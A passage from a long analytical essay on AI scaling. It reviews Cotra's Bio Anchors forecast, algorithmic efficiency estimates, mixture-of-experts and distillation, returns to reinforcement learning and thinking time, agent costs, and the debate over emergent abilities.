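In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander found that Cotra's forecast had been right about the things her critics attacked most. Progress came from compute, it was fairly smooth, and her forecasts of spending and of the price of compute were close. Her big mistake was expecting better algorithms to make training about 30% more efficient each year, when Epoch AI estimates the improvement was about 200%. Together with smaller errors in the same direction, this meant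 that effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the forecast 3.6-fold. Over five years, that compounds to a factor of 140,000 instead of 600. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, which updates a later model built on Cotra's, reports an even wider gap, with growth of about 12-fold against an expected 2.5-fold. With Epoch's figures, that later model puts human-level AI in about 2030.

Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of programs that recognise images. The compute needed to match AlexNet, a famous program from 2012, fell by a factor of 44 by 2019. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model, because it would be a harder target than one narrow benchmark. She also warned that she had spent less time on this part of her forecasting model than on any other.

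Alexander thinks the soundness of the comparison with the brain hardly mattered, because the forecast barely moves if one drops every approach except the most plausible one, the brain with a horizon of hours to days. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* rejects this defence. Averaging several estimates helps only if the method behind them is sound, and most of the computation in the evolutionary estimate comes from nematodes, tiny worms whose nervous systems seem irrelevant to training a language model. An absurdly high estimate that happens to cancel an absurdly low one gives no reason to trust the others. A commenter at Astral Codex Ten suspected that social pressure had set the date, and that with a correct figure for algorithmic progress Cotra would have adjusted something else to keep the conclusion respectable. Alexander replied that she had little freedom to choose, since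 the study she used was the only suitable one on algorithmic progress at the time.

The critics have a point about the method, but the arithmetic supports Alexander's view that the error came from the growth rate. A few years of growth can make up for a one-time, tenfold error in the parameter count, but a wrong growth rate makes the forecast worse every year.

### Text, experts and teachers

Cotra's conversion assumed a steady ratio between a model's parameter count and the computation it performs. She noted that this was only a rough empirical pattern, and developers have since deliberately departed from it.

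One reason to train a smaller model on more text than the Chinchilla ratio recommends is that it takes less compute to run. A developer trains a model once but may run it trillions of times, and each token of an answer takes about two operations per parameter. According to the refit, a 35-billion-parameter model trained on 4.2 trillion tokens should reach the same loss as Chinchilla, which has twice the parameters and was trained on a third of the text. Training the smaller model takes about one and a half times the compute, but each answer takes half as much. In September 2026, Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han wrote in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* that developers train frontier models on up to 100 times the Chinchilla ratio of text to parameters, partly because reinforcement learning also requires models to produce huge amounts of text.

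A second change makes "the number of parameters" ambiguous. In a traditional, or dense, model, every token passes through all the parameters. A mixture-of-experts model contains many separate blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small routing component that picks a few of them for each token, so its total parameter count is larger than the number used for any one token. Cotra mentioned an early example, Google's GShard, as an exception to her ratio. Mixture-of-experts is now a standard design.

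Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has about 1 trillion parameters but uses only about 32 billion of them, its active parameters, for each token. It has almost six times as many total parameters as GPT-3 but less than a fifth as many active ones. The rule of six operations per parameter per token applies to the active count, so a dense model with a trillion parameters would take about 31 times as much compute to train on the same text.

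Developers can also improve a small model by distillation, in which they train a large "teacher" model and then train a small "student" to imitate it. The student may learn from text the teacher wrote or from the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token. Those probabilities carry more information than ordinary text, which shows only the token that came next. A good student can make size look unimportant, even though its developer had to train a large model to produce it.

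### Small models that overtook Falcon

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, has collected the best-known cases of small models beating large ones. Her 2024 essay *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* is about rules that apply to a model once its training compute passes a set limit, and in it she asks whether bigger is always better. If compute is a poor guide to ability, such rules will apply to some of the wrong models. In *On the Slow Death of Scaling* she goes further, arguing that the link between training compute and performance is highly uncertain and changing fast. One of her examples is Meta's Llama 3 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that outperforms Falcon 180B, from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute. Another is Aya 23 8B, which beats the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM. Dubach points out in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* that Aya does this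 with 4.5% of the parameters. Hooker also plotted two years of entries to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, and found that small models were systematically overtaking much larger ones.

More training text isn't enough to explain Llama's win. Meta trained the model on about 15 trillion tokens, or almost 1,900 per parameter, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion, or 19 per parameter.

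| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Predicted loss above the floor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falcon 180B | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.107 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 0.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.204 |

The last column uses the refit, but the 2022 constants also put Falcon ahead. Given equally good text and methods, Falcon should predict text clearly better than Llama. Llama's higher leaderboard score must therefore come from something the formula leaves out, such as cleaner text, better training methods or later training that suited the tests. Developers also had a strong incentive to tune small models for a widely watched ranking, so the scores may exaggerate the difference in usefulness.

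Hooker's comparisons show that a newer small model can beat an older large one, but not that size has stopped helping among models released around the same time. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 with nearly the same recipe as the 8-billion version, and the larger model does much better. Whether scaling is dying depends on whether better training recipes replace scale or increase what a developer gets from it.

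### How much of algorithmic progress depends on scale

Like Aschenbrenner, researchers measure a better recipe by the factor by which it reduces the compute needed for the same performance. In 2024, Ho and colleagues applied this measure to hundreds of language models and estimated a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 2.8-fold a year. The uncertainty is large. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some assumptions could change some estimates by close to a factor of ten.

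Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the sources of the 22,000-fold efficiency gain. They trained small models, removed or replaced one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute each model then needed to reach a fixed loss. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, the changes they tested gave a 7.9-fold gain over the type of network researchers used before 2017, although multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7. Including published estimates for improvements they couldn't test, such as better data, still left the total gain below 100-fold.

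The missing gains appeared in experiments that varied the size of the models. The pre-2017 networks, called LSTMs, process a text one token at a time. Transformers, which replaced them and underlie today's large language models, can compare all the tokens in a passage directly. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach one fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss, which requires bigger models. The transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows, so its advantage widens. Extrapolating this trend to about 10²² FLOP, the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, gives a 352-fold gain from switching from LSTMs to transformers.

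Replacing Kaplan and colleagues' recipe with Chinchilla's also helps more at larger scale, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate that gain at 3.7-fold. All other changes contributed only 2.6-fold, bringing the total gain to about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of that total. At a very small compute budget of 10¹⁶ FLOP, total progress over the decade might be only 20-fold, less than the improvement in computer hardware.

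The extrapolation is long, since the largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters. The result is also sensitive to how fast the LSTM's loss falls, which few others have measured. But the two changes still accounted for most of the gain when the researchers made the difference between the two curves 25% larger or smaller. A factor of 6.5 between their total and the 22,000 remains unexplained, though better data might account for much of it.

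If they are right, the rate of algorithmic progress depends on the baseline. Compared with an LSTM, a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the one before, seems to grow about 63% more efficient each year, because the transformer's advantage widens with scale. Compared with a dense transformer, the same models are always about twice as efficient, so there is no growth.

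This undermines a common step in the argument from scale, which is to treat compute and algorithms as separate contributions. Aschenbrenner, for example, counts each as adding half an order of magnitude a year. If most algorithmic gains appear only when developers train larger models, the two are not separate, and a halt in the growth of compute would also slow algorithmic progress. This also suggests another reason for Cotra's error. Alexander attributes it to AlexNet being an easy target, where most of the simple improvements had already been made. A study of how little compute is needed to match a small, old program would also miss gains that appear only at large scale.

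Patel and Han found large gains that don't need scale, most of them from data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a publicly documented model design and a public collection of training text. They trained models on different combinations, using at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest budget, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text helped as much as using 12 times the compute, and switching from the 2019 design to the 2025 design helped as much as using 3.7 times the compute. Changing both together gave 1.57-fold progress a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, which is less than the 44-fold gain that multiplying the two separate gains would give.

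Patel and Han caution that model design still mattered, mainly because it made very large training runs possible by preventing the breakdowns that occur when thousands of chips train one model for months. This benefit can't show up in tests on small models. Careful filtering of text may also matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from poor text as well as good. Most of the improvements in data came from selecting better text from the same web crawl, and such gains can't continue forever.

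### Skills shrink, facts don't

The "densing law", which Xiao and colleagues proposed in *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024), expresses all these improvements as ability per parameter. A model's "capability density" is the estimated number of parameters a reference model would need to match its score on standard benchmarks, divided by the model's actual number of parameters. A 4-billion-parameter model that performs like an 8-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2. Xiao and colleagues fitted a line to the logarithm of the highest densities over time. According to *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026), the fit used 29 open base models and gave a doubling time of about 3.3 months.

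That is about a twelvefold increase in density every year. If the trend held, a model with fewer than 6 billion parameters could match this year's 70-billion-parameter model next year. After three years, fewer than 40 million parameters would be enough, which is hard to believe for any broad set of abilities. A common illustration of the law has a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 matching a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on standard tests, which is only a tenfold reduction in three years. Xiao and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody can yet measure a model's absolute capability, so their density measure depends on the reference model and the benchmarks.

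The law also fails for recall of unrelated facts. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, argues that skills such as reasoning and following instructions can be packed into fewer parameters, because a better method can do the same job with less, but that unrelated facts can't. A model can't deduce the year an obscure museum opened, so it has to store the year to answer from memory. Earlier research suggests that models can store two to four bits of factual information per parameter.

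Li wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Some ask for founding years, and others ask for a little-known computer scientist's field and one of their papers. Among 93 open-weight models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score. This has the same form as the per-tenfold claim about compute. In mixture-of-experts models, the total parameter count predicted scores better than the active parameter count, which makes sense if the facts are spread over all the experts.

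Li checked whether newer models score higher on factual knowledge than older ones of the same size. If the densing law applied to facts, scores at a fixed size would have risen by about 15 points a year. They rose by about 1.6 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Part of the smooth relation with size comes from how Li chose the questions. Li tested them on six models of increasing size and dropped any that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong, about 15% of the total. Those questions may well have been ambiguous, but removing them makes size look like a better predictor. Even so, the difference between 15 points and 1.6 is too large for the filter to explain easily. It supports the conclusion that small models have caught up with the skills of older large ones much more than with their knowledge, although a model that can search the web has less need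 to remember facts about museums.

Li also uses the test in reverse, estimating the size of models from their scores when developers keep it secret. The best estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 15 trillion. The top of that range is a twentieth of Cotra's 300 trillion, though her figure was for a transformative model. The estimates can be badly wrong. The method puts Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion parameters, at 18 billion, and a 70-billion-parameter model from Nvidia at about 490 billion. It also underestimates models that often decline to answer. It puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at about 236 billion parameters and the earlier Opus 4.6 at more than a trillion, a drop Li attributes to more frequent refusals rather than a smaller model.

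### GPT-4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview

The cleanest test of how size affects ability would be to enlarge a leading model and change nothing else. No company has published such a test, but two releases came close enough that people treated them as such tests, and their results seemed to support opposite conclusions.

In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which it described as its largest model for chat so far. This was Orion, the model that had reportedly disappointed the company the previous autumn. In OpenAI's launch figures, GPT-4.5 correctly answered 71% of the graduate-level science questions in the GPQA benchmark, compared with 54% for its predecessor, GPT-4o. On a high-school mathematics competition, GPT-4.5 scored 37% and GPT-4o scored 9%. But o3-mini, a far cheaper model that OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering, scored 87% on the same competition.

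Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, looked like the reverse. Leaked material described it as part of a new tier, larger than Anthropic's Opus models. On Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, the company's models had been gaining between 15 and 16 points a year. Mythos Preview scored roughly 8 points above Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, a gain that would have taken about half a year at the earlier rate.

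Very little of what people say about the size of these models comes from the companies, so these two cases are weak evidence that scaling failed in 2025 and worked again in 2026. The outside figures for OpenAI's models in the table come from a footnote in *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, which Claude wrote and which credits Epoch AI. The figure for Mythos Preview is a guess by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, based on how much compute Anthropic had.

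| Model | What the developer disclosed about size | Outside estimate of training compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | Nothing | About 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| GPT-4.5 | Largest chat model so far | More than 10²⁶ FLOP |
| GPT-5 | Nothing | About 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Claude Mythos Preview | No parameter count or compute | About 10²⁷ FLOP |

If these estimates are roughly right, GPT-4.5 was a smaller step than its reputation suggests. Earlier generations of GPT each used 70 to 100 times the compute of the one before. GPT-4.5 may have used only five to ten times as much as GPT-4, or between a third and a half of a generation on a logarithmic scale. Under the per-tenfold claim, an increase of that size should produce a moderate gain, so GPT-4.5 is weak evidence that scaling had stopped working. It is better evidence that making models larger was no longer the most efficient way to improve them, since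 GPT-5 came out six months later and was more capable, although it probably took less compute to train.

The case that size explains Mythos Preview's jump in ability is also weaker than it looks. Anthropic attributes the jump to advances by its human researchers, which it hasn't described. Greenblatt suspects that larger or better pretraining was a major cause. If the jump came mainly from a bigger model, that would explain why Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, fell back onto the company's earlier trend. But Anthropic may also have trained Opus 4.7 before its researchers could apply the new methods to it. And 10²⁷ FLOP would be roughly what the long-run trend in training compute predicts for a leading model in early 2026, so Mythos Preview may have been unusually large for Anthropic but not for the industry.

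The size of the jump is also uncertain. Only one model lies above the old trend line, so Anthropic's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.9-fold to 4.3-fold, depending on where one assumes the faster trend began. Calculating how many points a tenfold increase in compute added would require the training compute of both Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, and Anthropic has published neither.

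## Returns to reinforcement learning and to thinking time

GPT-4.5 lost to the far cheaper o3-mini on competition mathematics because OpenAI had used compute differently for o3-mini. Since 2024, developers have rapidly increased the compute they use for reinforcement learning and for inference, both of which can improve a model's performance without adding parameters. This reinforcement learning uses tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems or programs that must pass a set of tests. The model attempts each problem many times, a program marks the attempts, and training makes the reasoning behind the correct ones more likely. Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses to answer. A model that writes 10,000 tokens uses roughly 100 times as much as one that writes 100. The developer pays for reinforcement learning once per model, but long reasoning adds to the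 cost of every answer.

### The o1 chart

The debate about returns to reinforcement learning and thinking time began with a chart in OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced the company's first reasoning model, o1. The chart plots o1's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, against the compute used for reinforcement learning in the left panel and the compute used for answering in the right panel. The points in each panel lie close to a rising straight line.

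Both horizontal axes are logarithmic. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), read the values off the right panel and found that accuracy rises from about 20% to about 80% as compute grows a hundredfold. That is 30 points per tenfold increase, so each additional ten points requires about 2.15 times as much compute. If the model starts with one unit of compute per question, going from 20% to 30% takes 1.15 extra units, while going from 70% to 80% takes 54, about 46 times as much. This is the per-tenfold claim applied to accuracy on one exam instead of ability.

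The line can't go on for long, since another tenfold increase in compute would bring accuracy to 110%. It must be the middle of an S-shaped curve. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that a model making many separate attempts at a problem also improves along a nearly straight line on a logarithmic axis, so the chart alone can't establish that o1 uses its extra time any better than brute force. In OpenAI's brute-force results on AIME, o1 scored 74% with one attempt per problem and 83% with a majority vote over 64 attempts, so 64 times the compute added nine points.

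OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes. A later version has relative numbers, which confirm the hundredfold range, but no absolute amounts. A commenter on *o1 a technical primer* warned that the two axes probably cover very different amounts of compute, because a company can afford to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on training but nobody would spend that much on one exam answer.

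### Separating better reasoning from longer reasoning

Reinforcement learning makes models reason both better and for longer. Ord tried to measure the two effects separately in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025). He compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, which he assumed was the model it had started from. He plotted benchmark scores against the number of tokens each model wrote, drew a line through Sonnet 3.7's scores at different lengths, and used the line to estimate what Sonnet 3.7 would score with answers as long as Sonnet 3.5's. The difference between that estimate and Sonnet 3.5's score is the gain at the same length, and the rest of the improvement comes from writing more.

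| Benchmark | Gain at the same length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH, the longest reasoning used about 30 times as many tokens as the older model's answers. Two researchers at Epoch AI had earlier tested the reasoning model with its reasoning switched off, and attributed about half of the improvement to reinforcement learning and half to thinking time. But the model's output in that mode was still about twice as long as the older model's, which Ord's method corrects for.

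The figures come from one pair of models, and Anthropic hasn't confirmed that one was developed from the other. The older Sonnet would probably have gained little from writing 30 times as much, because reinforcement learning taught its successor to use the extra length. Without that training, most of the 34 points on MATH would disappear. Ord's split is therefore better evidence about who pays for the gains, and how often, than about what caused them.

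### What a tenfold increase buys

In the left panel of the o1 chart, a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raises accuracy only from about 33% to 66%. The line is about half as steep as the one for inference, so the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases. Ord concludes that going from 20% to 80% takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute, compared with 100 times as much inference compute. This fits a later OpenAI chart covering o1 and its successor o3, in which accuracy on a similar test rose from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases in reinforcement learning compute. With about ten times o1's reinforcement learning compute, o3 matched o1's scores using about a third of the tokens.

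Ord then estimates, more roughly, how much reinforcement learning would have to increase to match the hundredfold increase in pretraining compute behind each new generation of GPT. Earlier studies suggest that matching it with inference takes about a thousandfold increase, which is three tenfold increases. By his reading of the chart, reinforcement learning needs twice as many, or a millionfold increase. He calls this an educated guess, and it depends heavily on the slopes he read. If the line for reinforcement learning were as steep as the line for inference, the estimate would fall to a thousandfold increase.

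Reinforcement learning still gave a good return on added compute, because it started with so little. DeepSeek's R1-Zero used only 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025).

| Reinforcement learning | Total training compute | Growth in the total from the latest tenfold increase |
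| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 101 | |
| 10 | 110 | 1.09× |
| 100 | 200 | 1.8× |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 5.5× |
| 10,000 | 10,100 | 9.2× |

Even if every tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute brings the same gain, the first barely raises total training compute, while the fourth raises it nearly tenfold. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached the third row of the table by July 2025. Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not far behind, and expected perhaps another jump or two in reasoning ability before "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

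The table is simple arithmetic, but the gain from each tenfold increase is much less certain. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that Ord took his slopes from only a few data points, and that the slope depends on the training method. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, the best method improved more than twice as steeply as a common older one. Doubling the slope would close the whole gap that Ord found between reinforcement learning and inference. Those experiments used far less compute than o1 and o3, so they don't show what slope OpenAI gets now. But OpenAI had little reason to economise while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of its costs, and it has probably found better methods since.

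### Curves with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues wanted to predict the result of a long reinforcement learning run from its early part, as developers already do for pretraining. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour), mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters that learned to solve mathematics problems. Every 100 training steps they measured its pass rate on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training. They fitted these measurements with a sigmoid:

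*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*_mid / *C*)^*B*)

*R* is the pass rate after compute *C*, and *R*₀ is the pass rate at the start. *A* is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches as training continues. *C*_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve climbs.

Suppose a model starts at 20%, its ceiling is 60% and *B* is 1. With a hundredth of *C*_mid, it passes 20.4% of the problems. The next four tenfold increases take it to 23.6%, 40.0%, 56.4% and 59.6%. A developer who measured only the three middle values would see a straight line and expect another 16 points from the next tenfold increase, but the actual gain would be about 3 points.

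The researchers varied the rule for turning marks into parameter changes, the numerical precision of the model's last layer, which problems to drop once they became too easy, the number of problems per step, the limit on reasoning length, and the size of the model. Some choices changed the ceiling. In one comparison, higher precision in the last layer raised it from 52% to 61%. Many other choices mostly changed how fast the model approached the ceiling. Some settings that looked worse early on did better in the end. For example, with a reasoning limit of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000, the model learned more slowly but had a higher ceiling.

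In their largest test, they fitted the sigmoid to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and correctly predicted performance over the next 50,000. The fit gave a ceiling of 64.5%, and the measured curve levelled off near 65%. A power law fitted to the same data gave a ceiling of 100%, which dropped to 74% when they left out more of the early measurements. The sigmoid's ceiling stayed the same.

This is good evidence that returns to a fixed training setup run out, though a twofold extrapolation is small compared with the factors of 10,000 in Ord's argument. The ceiling was also estimated for only one model, one method and one set of problems. When Khatri and colleagues applied their method to Llama 4 Scout, a much larger mixture-of-experts model, it overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute and appeared to be heading for a higher ceiling. So parameter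 count still matters here, and a developer who improves pretraining also gets more from reinforcement learning, whereas Ord's exchange rates treat the two as independent.

Extrapolations can go wrong even when compute only doubles. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics and another on mathematics and programming. They fitted two curves to the first 200 steps, a sigmoid and a straight line on a logarithmic axis, and the fits were often nearly indistinguishable. When they almost doubled the compute, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the other levelled off. Predictions were less reliable for programming and planning tests than for mathematics.

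Cheng and colleagues also found that, after training, their models often solved more problems than before on the first attempt but fewer within 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics. On those tests, reinforcement learning seems to have made the models more reliable at what they could already sometimes do. But on BoxNet, a reasoning task that the original model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised first-attempt success from 3.8% to 9.9% and success within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.

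Companies report steady gains in their own large runs. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes gains that follow a straight line on a logarithmic axis as reinforcement learning continues, including on unseen tasks. Microsoft AI (2026) says it designed the reinforcement learning for its MAI-Thinking-1 model to sustain such gains over many thousands of steps. These runs are evidence that the straight part of the curve can be long, but as the worked example shows, we can't infer from them where it ends.

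### Which models gain from more time

The value of inference compute also depends on the model that uses it. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Scaling*, studied AI agents that work on one task for hours, testing and revising their solutions. Their data cover ten models and 71 tasks, from speeding up software to formal mathematics, and include each agent's best score so far at a series of checkpoints.

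The researchers measure progress by the odds, meaning a score divided by its distance from 100%. Each doubling of compute multiplies the odds by 2^κ, where κ depends on both the model and the kind of task. If κ is 0.2, a doubling raises an agent's score from 40% to 43.4%, or from 90% to 91.2%. To estimate each model's starting level and its κ, the researchers condensed its results on 29 other benchmarks into five numbers and weighted those numbers differently for the two estimates. Two models can therefore start at the same level and then diverge as compute increases, as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did in formal mathematics.

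The curves fitted to the earlier part of the runs predicted later average scores with a typical error of 2.3 points. Assuming no further progress gave an error of 3.1 points, and fitting a separate curve to each model gave 2.5, so knowing a model's general abilities helped only modestly.

The average score rose from 38.3 to 44.9 between the first and last intervals that Zheng and colleagues compared. It couldn't have fallen, because they counted each agent's best result so far. Over the same period, the share of models still improving on a given task fell from 83% to 48%. On some tasks, strong models had made nearly all their gains by 60% of the allotted time, so an early plateau isn't always a sign of weakness. The researchers also devised a rule for ending runs that no longer seemed worth continuing. In a replay of the recorded runs, the rule saved about a third of the time and lowered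 the score by 2.4% on one benchmark and 3.3% on the other. A forecaster therefore can't add a fixed amount to a model's present ability to account for ten times as much thinking.

### The cost of long reasoning

METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Ord used one of METR's charts to work out what agents cost per hour of human work. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on tasks that take a person 45 minutes and about $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. The total rose from roughly $10 to $240, about 25 times as much for a task less than three times as long. On tasks of an hour and a half, the limit of its ability, o3 cost $350 an hour and failed half the time, compared with about $120 an hour for a human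 software engineer.

Ord warns that the prices for OpenAI's models may be several times too high, because METR estimated them from the price of o1. The agents were also much cheaper on easier work, costing between 40 cents and $40 an hour at their most economical task lengths.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* replies that longer tasks naturally take more tokens, just as they take people more hours. Rising cost is a problem only if it rises relative to the cost of human work. Ord already makes that comparison by using hourly figures, so the disagreement is about whether new models handle longer tasks at the same low hourly cost or only by spending more per hour. Neither side's evidence settles this. Redwood suspects that most progress in 2025 was of the first kind, but its graphs use invented data to illustrate the idea. Ord found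 that hourly costs tended to rise with time horizon, but only in a small set of models with doubtful prices.

The cost of reaching a given level of ability also falls five- to tenfold a year, Epoch AI very roughly estimates. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost. Benchmarks may exaggerate the trend, since distilled models do especially well on them. Developers can also train models to reason more briefly. Meta penalised Muse Spark for long reasoning, and on some tests the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve the problems with far fewer tokens.

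If costs fall tenfold a year, an ability that is a hundred times too expensive for ordinary use becomes affordable in two years. Someone who needs a result only once may be able to pay the current price instead of waiting.

### Ord's forecast and the progress of 2026

Ord said in *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord* (February 2026) that he expected "a bit of slowdown this year", though perhaps not much, and appreciable slowing from 2027. He thought developers still had room for about two more tenfold increases in reinforcement learning.

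Ord's forecast of a slowdown in 2026 was wrong, at least for Anthropic, the company with the best measurements. Claude Mythos Preview jumped above Anthropic's earlier trend in April, and in November METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It is too early to judge Ord's forecast for 2027.

Ord's estimates of the returns to reinforcement learning could still be right, because developers may have compensated for poor returns with better methods or with pretraining, which he had described as stalled. Meta reports matching its previous model's abilities with less than a tenth of the pretraining compute. But developments in 2026 do count against inferring an early slowdown in AI as a whole from poor returns to reinforcement learning and thinking time.

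Ord also argued in the discussion that reinforcement learning mostly improves skills that developers can check automatically and care enough to train, so benchmarks now overstate progress on other skills. METR's estimate can't test that claim because it is based on well-specified tasks, where he would expect the largest gains.

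## How lower error turns into abilities

Chinchilla had slightly lower loss than Gopher and scored clearly higher on benchmarks. Loss averages over every token in ordinary text, and most of those tokens are irrelevant to any given task. Benchmarks usually give credit only for whole answers. A smooth fall in loss can therefore come with slow gains on a task, sudden gains or none.

### Abilities that seemed to appear from nowhere

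*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than chance and large ones did much better. The paper calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and concludes that such abilities can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a test of simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several tenfold increases in training compute, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA did the same at 68 billion. On MMLU, models trained with about 10²² FLOP or less scored about as well as chance, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as much compute scored far better.

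A benchmark score that stays flat as models grow can still rise at a larger scale. The Word in Context benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the model's basic design might be to blame. Google later trained PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model with the same basic design, and it scored well above chance.

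Emergence soon entered arguments about AI risk, because it seemed to mean that a larger model might acquire a dangerous ability without warning.

### Ten tokens, all of them right

Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and a test gives credit only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰. That is 0.6% when *p* is 0.6, 35% when *p* is 0.9 and 90% when *p* is 0.99. Raising *p* from 0.6 to 0.9 adds three correct tokens per answer on average and 34 points to the score, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 adds less than one correct token but about 55 points.

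In the table below, each row halves the loss on the answer's tokens, as a series of ever larger models might.

| Loss per token | Chance that a token is right | Correct tokens out of ten | Whole answers right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 45% | 4.5 | 0.03% |
| 0.4 | 67% | 6.7 | 1.8% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 8.2 | 14% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 9.0 | 37% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 9.5 | 61% |
| 0.025 | 98% | 9.8 | 78% |

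Returns diminish from the start if we count correct tokens, but if we count whole answers, the score barely changes at first, then rises sharply, then begins to level off. Small tests make the rise look even more abrupt. A model that gets 0.6% of answers right has a 55% chance of scoring zero on a 100-question test, and the tester may conclude that it can't do the task.

### The dispute over scoring

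Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that this kind of arithmetic explains most of the reported jumps. They tested four models from the GPT-3 family on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. Under all-or-nothing scoring, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. When they scored the same outputs by how many tokens had to change to correct each answer, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also generated many more test questions and found that even the smallest model beat chance under all-or-nothing scoring.

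Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-bench, where more than 92% of the claimed jumps occurred under just two of 39 scoring rules. One was exact match, and the other gives full credit on a multiple-choice question if the model rates the correct option as the most probable, and nothing otherwise. With two options, a shift in the model's probability for the correct one from 49% to 51% takes the score from zero to one. LaMDA's jumps on such questions disappeared when they scored the probabilities directly. They also deliberately produced jumps in networks that process images by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

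Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact match can hide gradual improvement, and had found that on six BIG-bench tasks the loss fell even while small models were still scoring near chance. But they thought this explanation was incomplete, and in a later post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei replied that he had seen no substantial evidence that smooth measures could predict the strict scores of larger models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, denies that the abilities "evaporate" under other metrics. It also criticises one of Schaeffer and colleagues' tests for setting a very high threshold for what counts as a jump.

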